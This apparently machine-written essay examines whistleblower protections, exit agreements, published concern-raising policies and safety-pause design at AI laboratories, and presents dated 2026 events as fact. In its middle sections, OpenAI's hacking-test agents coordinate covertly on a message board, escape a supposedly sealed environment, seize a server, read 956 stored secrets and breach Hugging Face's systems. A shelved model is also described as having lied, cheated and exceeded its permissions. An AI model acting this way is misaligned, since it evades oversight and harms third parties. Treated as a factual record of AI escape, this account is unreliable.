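OpenAI's directors risked their board seats by challenging Altman. Until May 2024, employees who left the company and criticised it could risk far more, because OpenAI could threaten to cancel their vested equity. OpenAI has since dropped that threat, and in 2026 chief executives signed a public warning about AI alongside their staff. Speaking about the danger in general has become much less risky, but that may not help an engineer who wants to halt a particular training run.

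### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams and resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to disparage it, and he refused. In May he revealed that the shares he expected to lose by refusing made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the shares at $1.7–2 million.

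*Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, describes how OpenAI's agreements worked. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later criticised the company, could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned. Signatories could not even mention that the agreement existed, so colleagues still at OpenAI had little chance of hearing about it. More than 500 people may have signed.

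The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the agreements in Vox on 17 May. The next day Altman promised that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested shares, and the company later told former staff that it had never cancelled any. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and released most former staff from it. Altman said he had not known that the agreements let OpenAI take shares back, but Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on this. Anthropic removed non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements that summer.

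According to OpenAI, nobody ever lost vested shares by refusing to sign, but the threat still kept people quiet for years. An engineer whom OpenAI dismissed after a safety stop would presumably have had to choose between keeping the shares and being free to explain what had happened.

Staff who leave can still forfeit unvested shares, with or without an exit agreement.

### The Right to Warn letter

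On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against people who disclose risks. They argued that existing whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws "focus on illegal activity" and many dangers from AI break no law.

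Of the seven people who signed by name, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked for the company in question. All four signatories who were still at OpenAI stayed anonymous, as one would expect if they feared their employer, though four people are too few to prove much.

The named signatories have mostly done well. Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic, and Kokotajlo runs a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. AI safety researchers have an advantage over the accountants and salespeople who exposed corporate frauds, because several employers in their field share their worries and want their skills.

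### AIWI's 22 cases

AIWI has published case studies of six named people and 16 anonymous disclosures. It campaigns for stronger protection and did not ask any of the companies for comment, so its accounts mainly give the insiders' side.

The six named cases, which include Kokotajlo's, turned out very differently for the people involved. According to AIWI, three of the six founded organisations that now work to hold AI companies to account. Shane Jones, who warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexual pictures, still works at Microsoft. Google pushed out Timnit Gebru after executives blocked a paper on AI risks that her manager had approved. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed. The other two are Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal documents from Facebook, and Jack Poulson, who resigned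 from Google over a censored search engine for China.

AIWI reports that all of these cases led to some change at the company, but it chose them from more than 70, and people nobody listened to are less likely to become well known. The companies also vary a lot, so a car maker's treatment of Krupski is weak evidence about how an AI laboratory would treat an engineer.

The 16 anonymous cases all reached the public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. Some of the cases in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* have little to do with laboratory staff's safety concerns, including reports of slow progress on OpenAI's data centres and federal employees' accounts of how the government was using Grok. But in one case, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said that the company had cut safety evaluations of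 its main models from months to days. In another, former employees of X and xAI said that safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the company's tools could produce sexual images of children. Both groups had recognised a danger and withheld their names when they went to the press. In the xAI case at least, they did so after internal warnings had failed, so fear and a sense that internal warnings were futile both seem to have played a part.

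In February 2026 a single unnamed source told The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. The team reportedly gave it access to staff messages, emails and documents, then fed it news articles so it could work out who had seen the leaked information. A company has good reason to look for people who leak trade secrets, but the same tool could find an employee who told a reporter about a skipped safety test. Staff who believe the report may keep quiet whether or not anyone uses the tool that way.

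Laboratory staff may fear subtle, indirect consequences more than dismissal. In *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, AIWI quotes insiders who expected such consequences and did not know their employer's procedures for raising concerns. Milliken and colleagues heard similar accounts from employees in other industries, but people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity are not a random sample of laboratory staff. A proper survey would help. AIWI and Coventry University have designed one that asks staff at six AI companies what stops them from speaking up, but they were still recruiting respondents in June 2026.

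### OpenAI's policy, clause by clause

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first large AI company to publish its policy on raising concerns. It expanded the policy from 3 pages to 13 in January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers everyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors.

The definition of an AI safety concern covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology "could pose a risk of harm" to customers, third parties or society. The examples range from a breach of OpenAI's own safety rules to "emerging risk from new model capabilities". The person raising the concern doesn't have to show that the danger is illegal, imminent or even likely. Good faith requires only a reasonable belief that the concern needs more attention. The concern of the engineer in the earlier example, who can't explain odd network traffic, would easily qualify.

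The definition of retaliation also appears broad. It covers dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities, harassment and subtler treatment such as "a pattern of intentionally isolating you". But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management".

Any employer would want a provision like this, because without it people about to lose their jobs for poor work could protect themselves by raising a concern. But much of what a person fears from a mistaken stop can take the form of honest feedback. Suppose the engineer halts a run, the traffic turns out to come from a logging tool, and the manager writes in the next review that the engineer overreacts under pressure. The manager may sincerely believe this, but the engineer still loses a promotion because of the review, and the policy offers no clear way to challenge it. The word "intentionally" leaves another gap, because colleagues can drift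 away from someone who made them miss a deadline without meaning to punish anybody.

The policy also treats reports of misconduct and reports of danger differently. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. In some cases, including those involving retaliation, it may check on the person again 30–45 days after the investigation closes. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and decides whether "the right decision makers" have enough information. It can pass the concern to senior leaders or to the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation, sets no deadline for it, and promises only to tell the person when it has finished.

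The policy is a reasonable way to handle a long argument about whether a type of model is too dangerous to build, but it doesn't help someone who has 15 minutes to decide whether to call a stop. It doesn't cover halting a run, and work can continue while the compliance team considers a concern.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy on raising concerns the most comprehensive at any leading AI company and finds that it fully or partly adopts 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But AIWI doubts that staff could enforce OpenAI's promise not to retaliate in court, since most American technology companies reserve the right to dismiss employees at will. The policy also gives people no way to appeal the outcome.

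### What the other laboratories have published

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025 and updated it in March 2026. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing powerful models safely. Other policies, which were not public at the time, cover everything else. Under the published rules, someone worried about a danger that the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't mention can't be sure of protection.

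AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Reports about that officer go to the company's president. A founder has the power to act on a report, but staff may hesitate to complain to a founder about a project the founders want finished. Anthropic promises internal and external reviews of whether it follows the policy, a promise AIWI says no other leading AI company had made.

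| Company | Policy published by January 2026 | Safety concerns it covers | Score for letting staff report safety concerns despite secrecy agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Any good-faith concern about harm | 7 out of 10 |
| Anthropic | Partial policy | Suspected breaches of its own safety rules | 10 out of 10 |
| Google DeepMind | None, or only fragments | Not public | 7 out of 10 (Google) |
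| Meta | None, or only fragments | Not public | 0 out of 10 |
| xAI | None, or only fragments | Not public | 0 out of 10 |

The scores come from an index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and are based on what companies have said publicly. A company that scores zero may treat its staff well, but they have no published promise to rely on. In the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies said their policies protect people who report in good faith without being certain.

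Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the group's campaign for published policies. AIWI would not name the company.

### What the law protects

A company can rewrite its own policy, so staff also need to know which protections a court would enforce. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the first American state law specifically to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. It forbids retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to people who use it, and report to their directors every quarter.

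| Law | What it protects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Reports of catastrophic danger, or of breaches of the act, by staff responsible for critical safety risks | Lesser dangers, and staff in other roles |
| General whistleblower laws in California and New York | Reports that an employer is breaking the law and, in New York, of a substantial and specific danger to the public | Vague or unlikely dangers that break no law |
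| EU whistleblowing directive and AI Act | Reports of suspected breaches of EU law | Dangers that EU law does not cover, and most disclosures to the press |

SB 53 covers only staff who are "responsible" for critical risks. This limit matters for safety stops because an engineer who maintains the computers behind a training run may notice something odd before any safety researcher does, but may not be covered. OpenAI's policy opens its anonymous channel to everyone, which AIWI takes as a sign that the company interprets the law broadly.

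The general state laws cover more people. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, warns that employees dismissed after complaining about weak AI safeguards may sue under California's Labor Code or section 740 of New York's Labor Law. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, the European Union began protecting people who report breaches of the AI Act in August 2026. The EU's AI Office launched a tool for anonymous reports in November 2025.

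Federal whistleblower law has a large gap. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report securities violations, does not cover those who complain only inside their company. Calling a safety stop is an internal act, so it would not by itself qualify for this protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would help by banning retaliation, overriding secrecy agreements, letting employees sue in open court and awarding them double back pay. Congress had not passed the bill by spring 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress does so before the current session ends in January 2027. Policy analyst Iskander Haykel also told Transformer that a federal law built around familiar ideas such as public health might not cover less familiar risks, such as AI systems that are very good at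 persuasion.

All these laws best protect someone who has evidence of a serious danger and reports it. At a 1% chance of an accident, the organisation in the earlier example should halt the run, but a lawyer would struggle to call the danger "substantial and specific". The engineer who halts the run has also done more than report a danger, so the company could argue that it was disciplining them for halting a run without good reason, not for raising a concern.

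### Chief executives sign a warning

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival laboratories published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the automation of AI research, in case the world ever needs them. Two of OpenAI's models had recently escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the incident had alarmed people inside and outside the laboratories.

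Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement. By early August it had 1,324 signatures, according to the software developer and blogger Willison. Nanda and Ziegler, who had signed the Right to Warn letter two years earlier, also signed it.

Right to Warn accused companies of silencing their staff, whereas "Pacing the Frontier" asked no company to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the second letter, so their employees who signed it were agreeing with their employers. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

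Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, or nearly a quarter, are anonymous in a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication. Many of the anonymous signatories worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive was near the top of the list. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers, but if others were worried about their careers, the chief executive's signature had not reassured them.

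Most employees did not sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary by the AI blogger thezvi, reports that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals come from LinkedIn, and many employees may have disagreed with the statement or never seen it, so these percentages don't measure how many were afraid.

### A resignation and the replies to it

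Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. Coxon wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, a previous employer, was acting responsibly. The post drew more than 100 million views.

Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic, though not in the way Kokotajlo had expected to. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares vest only after six months and that Coxon left after four. Coxon kept shares in OpenAI, and the reports mention no attempt to stop Coxon from speaking out. Coxon told Axios that they had never seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. Coxon's warning was about where the race between companies would lead, not about a particular model or test.

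Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, wrote that senior employees tended to be more worried than junior ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, notes that Marks was speaking in a personal capacity. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. All three still worked at Anthropic when they wrote.

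None of these reports mentions punishment, but they appeared within days, too soon for anyone to notice a missed promotion. The replies were also a mild test of Anthropic's tolerance, because its chief executive had already endorsed a similar worry. An employee who publicly called a specific model unsafe while the company was trying to sell it would test that tolerance much more.

Joshua Achiam's case at OpenAI came a little closer to such a test. In October 2025 Achiam publicly criticised the company for sending subpoenas to non-profits that had opposed it. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded the small team Achiam led, which promoted the company's mission, though Achiam was still at OpenAI that July. Nothing published links the disbanding to the criticism, but an anxious colleague might still suspect a link, and OpenAI would find it hard to disprove one.

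### Whether any of this helps the engineer on call

Public warnings from senior people probably make it easier to raise an alarm. An engineer who worries about a model connecting to outside machines no longer sounds eccentric at a company whose research leaders talk openly about extinction. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement partly because it would help to establish "common knowledge", meaning people would know that others shared their concern. Staff who know that their colleagues are worried have less reason to fear being the only one to object.

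But signing a statement costs an employer almost nothing, while halting a run costs millions of dollars. A manager can sincerely want governments to slow the whole industry and still resent an engineer who slows only the manager's own company. Managers could even cite the July statement as an argument against stopping, since it says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

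Signing a letter as a large group protects staff, as acting together protected the crane operators at Koper, because a laboratory could not easily dismiss 500 people for it. An engineer who halts a run alone at night lacks that protection, since the log shows only one name. Hubinger and Marks are also well enough known that they would quickly find other work, whereas a junior engineer would find it harder. In the Chinese boardrooms, too, the better-known directors dissented more often.

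A stop may look like a mistake within hours, while a forecast about the next ten years can't be proved wrong that soon.

Suppose this openness halved the engineer's penalty for a stop that is never shown to be justified, from 2 units to 1. In the two-threshold model, the personal threshold would fall from 56% to about 29%, which is an improvement but still far above the organisation's 1%.

Encouragement seems to work best when it comes from the person in charge and is about the task at hand, as when the surgeon told medical students that their opinion mattered. The nearest equivalent at a laboratory would be the head of a training run telling the people on call to halt it if in doubt. General encouragement from the top has worked less well. Rodney Rocha did not send his email about Columbia, despite NASA's safety posters.

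## The 2026 training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In June 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI faced nearly the same decision as the imaginary engineer who saw odd network traffic, and they let the work continue. Two weeks later, AI models in the same kind of test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since changed its rules on when to stop, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have announced costly pauses.

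### May to July at OpenAI

The tests measured how well OpenAI's models could hack. The models worked as agents, acting on their own for long periods, in a research environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off from the internet. OpenAI's technical report, released on 26 August, describes what its staff saw and did.

In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. More than a month later, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know about the message board.

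On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to one of the hacking tests and found that agents were using the message board and moving through the network via a shared server. The staff on call advised that stopping the test "was not required". Agents had taken administrator control of that server the day before, but responders found evidence of this only on 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused the server to go down.

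Staff then took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt it. OpenAI approved a restart, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day, and they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe.

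The alert that finally led to a stop came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began shutting down the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets and gained control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. The next day, OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

Stopping can be much faster. According to OpenAI's account of outside tests involving its models, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, stopped the related tests and contained the activity within roughly an hour. By then, though, people in the field had heard about Hugging Face, so the institute's staff had good reason to take an odd signal seriously.

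### Why the June test continued

OpenAI does not attribute the advice of 27 June to fear of blame. It gives no reason for the advice at all.

The published facts best fit a failure to recognise the danger. Responders knew what the agents were doing, but the test required the agents to hack, so some hacking in the wrong place may have looked like a nuisance rather than an emergency. The leaders who dealt with the July outage knew even less. Two groups of staff had seen the message board, but the people in charge did not learn why it mattered, much as Aldrich never heard about the O-rings. In its public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that weak escalation contributed to the incident and that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response" ("could have" in the technical report).

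There is less evidence of futility, since no published account describes anyone asking for a stop and being refused. But OpenAI has promised to clarify who may stop a run, and it is building tools that would let responders halt tests "quickly and conclusively". This suggests that in June staff may have been unsure of their authority and had no easy way to use it, which could have made them hesitate even if they weren't afraid of anyone.

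Fear can't be ruled out either, because OpenAI had little reason to disclose it. Lawyers helped run the company's response. About two days before the technical report came out, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena about the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The phrase "not required" also hints that staff asked whether they had to stop rather than whether it was safe to continue, though two words in a company's summary are weak evidence. If so, anyone who wanted a stop had to make the case for it, as Thiokol's engineers did before the Challenger launch.

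The independent review covers in detail why agents joined the attack, but it does not address why people let the June test continue. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. The review leaves out people's decisions because OpenAI's own investigation process was outside its scope, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains, and because nearly all the records date from after the July restart.

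METR, the reviewer, depends on good relations with AI companies. It acknowledges that worry about discouraging firms from inviting outsiders in affected some of its judgment calls during drafting, but it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes an earlier METR proposal to let investigators of serious incidents interview staff. Asking the people on call that night what would have changed their advice would probably reveal more than reading another thousand agent records.

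### The 30-minute rule

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a default to pause. Automated monitors now check the models' actions and written reasoning. When the monitors detect something worrying, the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as one for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

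A person who wants to continue a test now has half an hour to find a reason that others will accept, whereas previously the person who wanted to stop it needed one. The engineer in the earlier example could not have traced the odd traffic in that time, so the run would have stopped even if everyone on the call thought the traffic was probably harmless.

The rule would have changed the outcome on 27 June if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. Responders had already confirmed that the alert was genuine, so they would have had no grounds to continue. On 19 July, if the rule had applied from the first alert, staff would have paused the tests by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

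A default also changes what the person on call stands to lose, much as the duty to report probably does for Virginia Mason's nurses. Suppose, using guessed inputs for the two-threshold model, that the default cuts the penalty for an unvindicated stop from 2 units to 0.1 and raises the blame for a missed stop from 3 to 10. The personal threshold then falls from 56% to about 1%, which matches the organisation's threshold.

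People still have to carry out the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, calls it automatic, but OpenAI says in its own documents only that it expects staff to pause. Airline pilots have a clearer rule, which is to abandon an unstable approach, yet they land from nearly all of them, mostly because they trust their own judgment. A responder who has seen a hundred harmless alerts could easily decide that the next one is harmless too and treat that judgment as final.

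OpenAI is working on a system that would terminate a test if nobody answers the page within a short time. This would help if an engineer sleeps through the page, but not if the engineer answers it and lets the test continue out of overconfidence. The company says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

The default also depends on an alert from a monitor, but in late May it was people who noticed the problem. OpenAI says it will make sure employees' concerns reach the right teams, but it has not said that an employee's concern starts the 30-minute clock. An engineer who sees something the monitors missed may still have to argue for a stop.

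OpenAI has also promised to specify who can approve a restart. That could matter as much as the power to stop, since the company had already halted these tests in July and resumed them four days before the breach.

### Pauses announced from the top

Executives at both companies announced much larger stops in the months that followed.

| Stop | Who decided | What prompted it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
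| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds its largest planned run (announced 18 August) | Company leaders, partly under an existing safety policy | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking | "Great cost and delays", with no figure |
| Anthropic pauses training of unreleased models for several weeks (disclosed around 1 September) | The company, which named no individual | Two incidents, one of them in a UK AI Security Institute test | No figure |
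| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | The company, with its safety chief giving the reasons | Poor results in internal safety tests | A launch planned for October |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model (30 November) | Announced by chief executive Dario Amodei | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

#### OpenAI's August pause

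An existing rule settled part of the August decision for OpenAI's leaders. The company's Preparedness Framework, a safety policy first published in 2023, required it to slow development of any model that might have "critical" hacking ability until it had the right safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had this ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. But companies can change their own rules. OpenAI said the same month that it was rewriting the framework, and in February Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe.

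Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. Experts told her that the computing used to investigate the breach probably cost $4–15 million. Pausing the training may well have cost far more. The new monitoring adds a continuing expense equal to roughly 20% of the computing it monitors.

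The pause seems to have helped OpenAI's reputation, at least among people who worry about safety. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called it a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without it. Several senior safety staff had just left, including Joshua Achiam and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. A pause can help a laboratory compete for such people even if customers don't care about it.

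The breach itself did OpenAI a lot of harm. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that the monitoring OpenAI had neglected was "101". The pause probably undid some of that harm, though nobody can cleanly separate its effect from that of the breach.

#### Anthropic's August pause

Anthropic got less credit for its pause. In mid-August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later it revealed that it had paused some training for several weeks after incidents reported in late July, so the pause may already have been under way when it made the earlier statement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the two companies' pauses were "a good first step" but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable slowing instead of ad hoc decisions. Some people in the industry credited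 "Pacing the Frontier", the July staff letter, with prompting both pauses. The timing is consistent with that, but also with the simpler explanation that both companies paused because they had just seen their models attack real systems.

#### The shelved model

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra before it could do any harm outside the company. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its permissions and the other on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

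The commercial cost was probably modest. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so it still had a new model to sell. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The effect on its reputation was mixed. It could show that it had kept to its own standard, but it also got headlines about a model that lied and cheated.

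Earlier in 2026, OpenAI temporarily took another model offline to build new safeguards. thezvi praised the decision and noted that OpenAI had kept the news off its official account for fear of it looking like self-promotional hype.

#### Anthropic's November delay

Amodei announced the latest delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Anthropic will not begin pretraining its next model until January, and will spend the time improving security and alignment. It has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Smaller-scale research continues.

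Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project modelled the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026). Its median estimate is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, about 5–7% of the delay's length. Part of the reason the effect is so small is probably that smaller-scale research is continuing. The forecast doesn't measure safety, the delay's main purpose, and six weeks of work could make Anthropic's next model safer without making it much later. But the forecast gives critics grounds to call the pause a token gesture, and it is too soon to tell whether Anthropic's standing has risen or fallen.

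### What junior staff can conclude

These pauses should ease the worry that calling a stop is futile, because staff who thought their company would never accept an expensive delay for safety now have several examples to the contrary.

The pauses are weaker evidence about fear because executives who pause their own company's work have no manager to displease and can explain the decision to the public in their own words. Toner and others praised OpenAI for pausing without waiting for proof that the held training run would have caused harm, but an engineer who halts a run at night has no such audience.

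The executives also had much stronger evidence than an engineer on call usually has. Two of the four stops followed attacks or unauthorised actions that had already happened, and a third followed measured test results. No incident prompted Amodei's delay, but he had weeks to consider it and the authority to enforce it. None of the executives had to act on a 1% chance of disaster with only 15 minutes to decide.

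None of the published accounts describes a junior employee who halted an expensive run on weak evidence, found nothing wrong and was no worse off afterwards. Two episodes come closest. On 19 July, incident responders began shutting down the hacking tests, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they suffered for it. But they had found an intrusion into the company's own systems, which made the stop easy to defend. Unlike Thiokol's engineers, the researchers who raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra got a result, but the reports don't reveal how senior they were or whether raising the concerns felt risky.

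## Designing a pause that laboratory staff will use

A junior employee who wants to halt an expensive run on weak evidence needs a rule to point to. Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out how they will handle catastrophic risks from their models. These frameworks cover executives' decisions in some detail but include little about who can stop a run overnight.

### What the companies' own rules allow

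Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks well enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The company needs approval from both bodies only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. This version took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

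Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously if they like, and can choose a recipient who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. At least 200 employees see the company's risk reports without redactions, so many people could notice a misleading claim, but the policy gives none of them the power to pause anything. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but its leaders make that decision.

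According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its original 2023 policy to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) offers the best comparison of other companies. It scores 12 frameworks against 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two of the criteria are most relevant here.

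| Company | Protection for staff who speak up | Commitment to halt development if safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (older policy) | 90% | 50% |
| G42 | 90% | 25% or less |
| Microsoft | 75% | 25% or less |
| xAI | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 50% |
| Meta | 25% or less | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% or less | 25% or less |

In its framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model that reached a critical level of danger. A safety advisory group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it, and the board can reverse their decision. Google DeepMind's framework referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Both frameworks are changing. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 edition of Google DeepMind's.

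The scores measure what companies have promised, and a company may do better or worse than that. A company can score 90% for speaking up and still have no way to stop a run. In its older policy, Anthropic promised internal emergency procedures, including pausing training, but its current policy has no equivalent. NVIDIA scored highest on emergency planning, at 75%, largely because it commits to regular safety drills.

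### What each design would change

In the table below, as in the two-threshold model, b is the harm to a person who calls a stop that nobody vindicates, m is the blame for a missed stop, and v is the chance that others recognise a correct stop as correct. Lowering b or raising m or v lowers the personal threshold. Making an override less likely also lowers it for anyone who stops work for reasons of conscience.

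| Design | What it changes for the person who calls the stop | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short pause that any technical worker can start | Lowers b | Toyota's cord is similar; untested at an AI laboratory |
| Limits fixed in advance | Lowers b and raises m | Mixed results with executives and pilots; OpenAI has adopted one but published no results |
| Restart decided by people who don't own the schedule | Makes an override less likely | Tested only on related decisions, such as dropping a failing product |
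| Record naming whoever overrides a warning | Lowers b and makes an override less likely | Untested as a package |
| Joint triggers | Lower b | In use for reports of sexual assault; untested for stopping work |
| Random practice pauses | Lower b | Theory and a factory survey support the principle; untested for stopping work |
| Later checks on pay and promotion | Lower b | Untested as a protection |
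| Published counts and response times | Raise v | Toyota and hospitals count alerts; the effect of publishing the figures is untested |
| Route to embedded evaluators | Raises v and makes an override less likely | Two short pilots, neither of which tested it as a route for staff |

### A short pause that anyone can start

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out the most detailed proposal, for a scenario in which the American government has taken over the development of AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Any technical worker who suspected extreme and imminent danger could have a training run halted at once by asking a duty contact, who would carry out the halt. Senior staff would take turns as the contact and would have no dealings with the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping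 it.

The longer a pause lasted, the more senior its approver would have to be. The worker might have to give the compliance and risk teams a written justification within the hour. If those teams found the threat credible, the case would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours, and the board would make the final decision.

Making the first pause short helps both the organisation and the worker. Suppose the $10 million halt in the earlier example lasts 40 hours, or $250,000 an hour. If an hour is long enough to find out whether the danger is real, and the accident would cost $1 billion, the pause is worth taking when its chance of preventing the accident is above 0.025%. A hundred such pauses would cost $25 million, and would break even if together they had a one-in-forty chance of preventing the accident. The cost of idle computers is therefore a weak objection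 to short pauses, though a strong one to long pauses. The worker also has less to fear, because colleagues are more likely to forgive a lost hour than a lost week.

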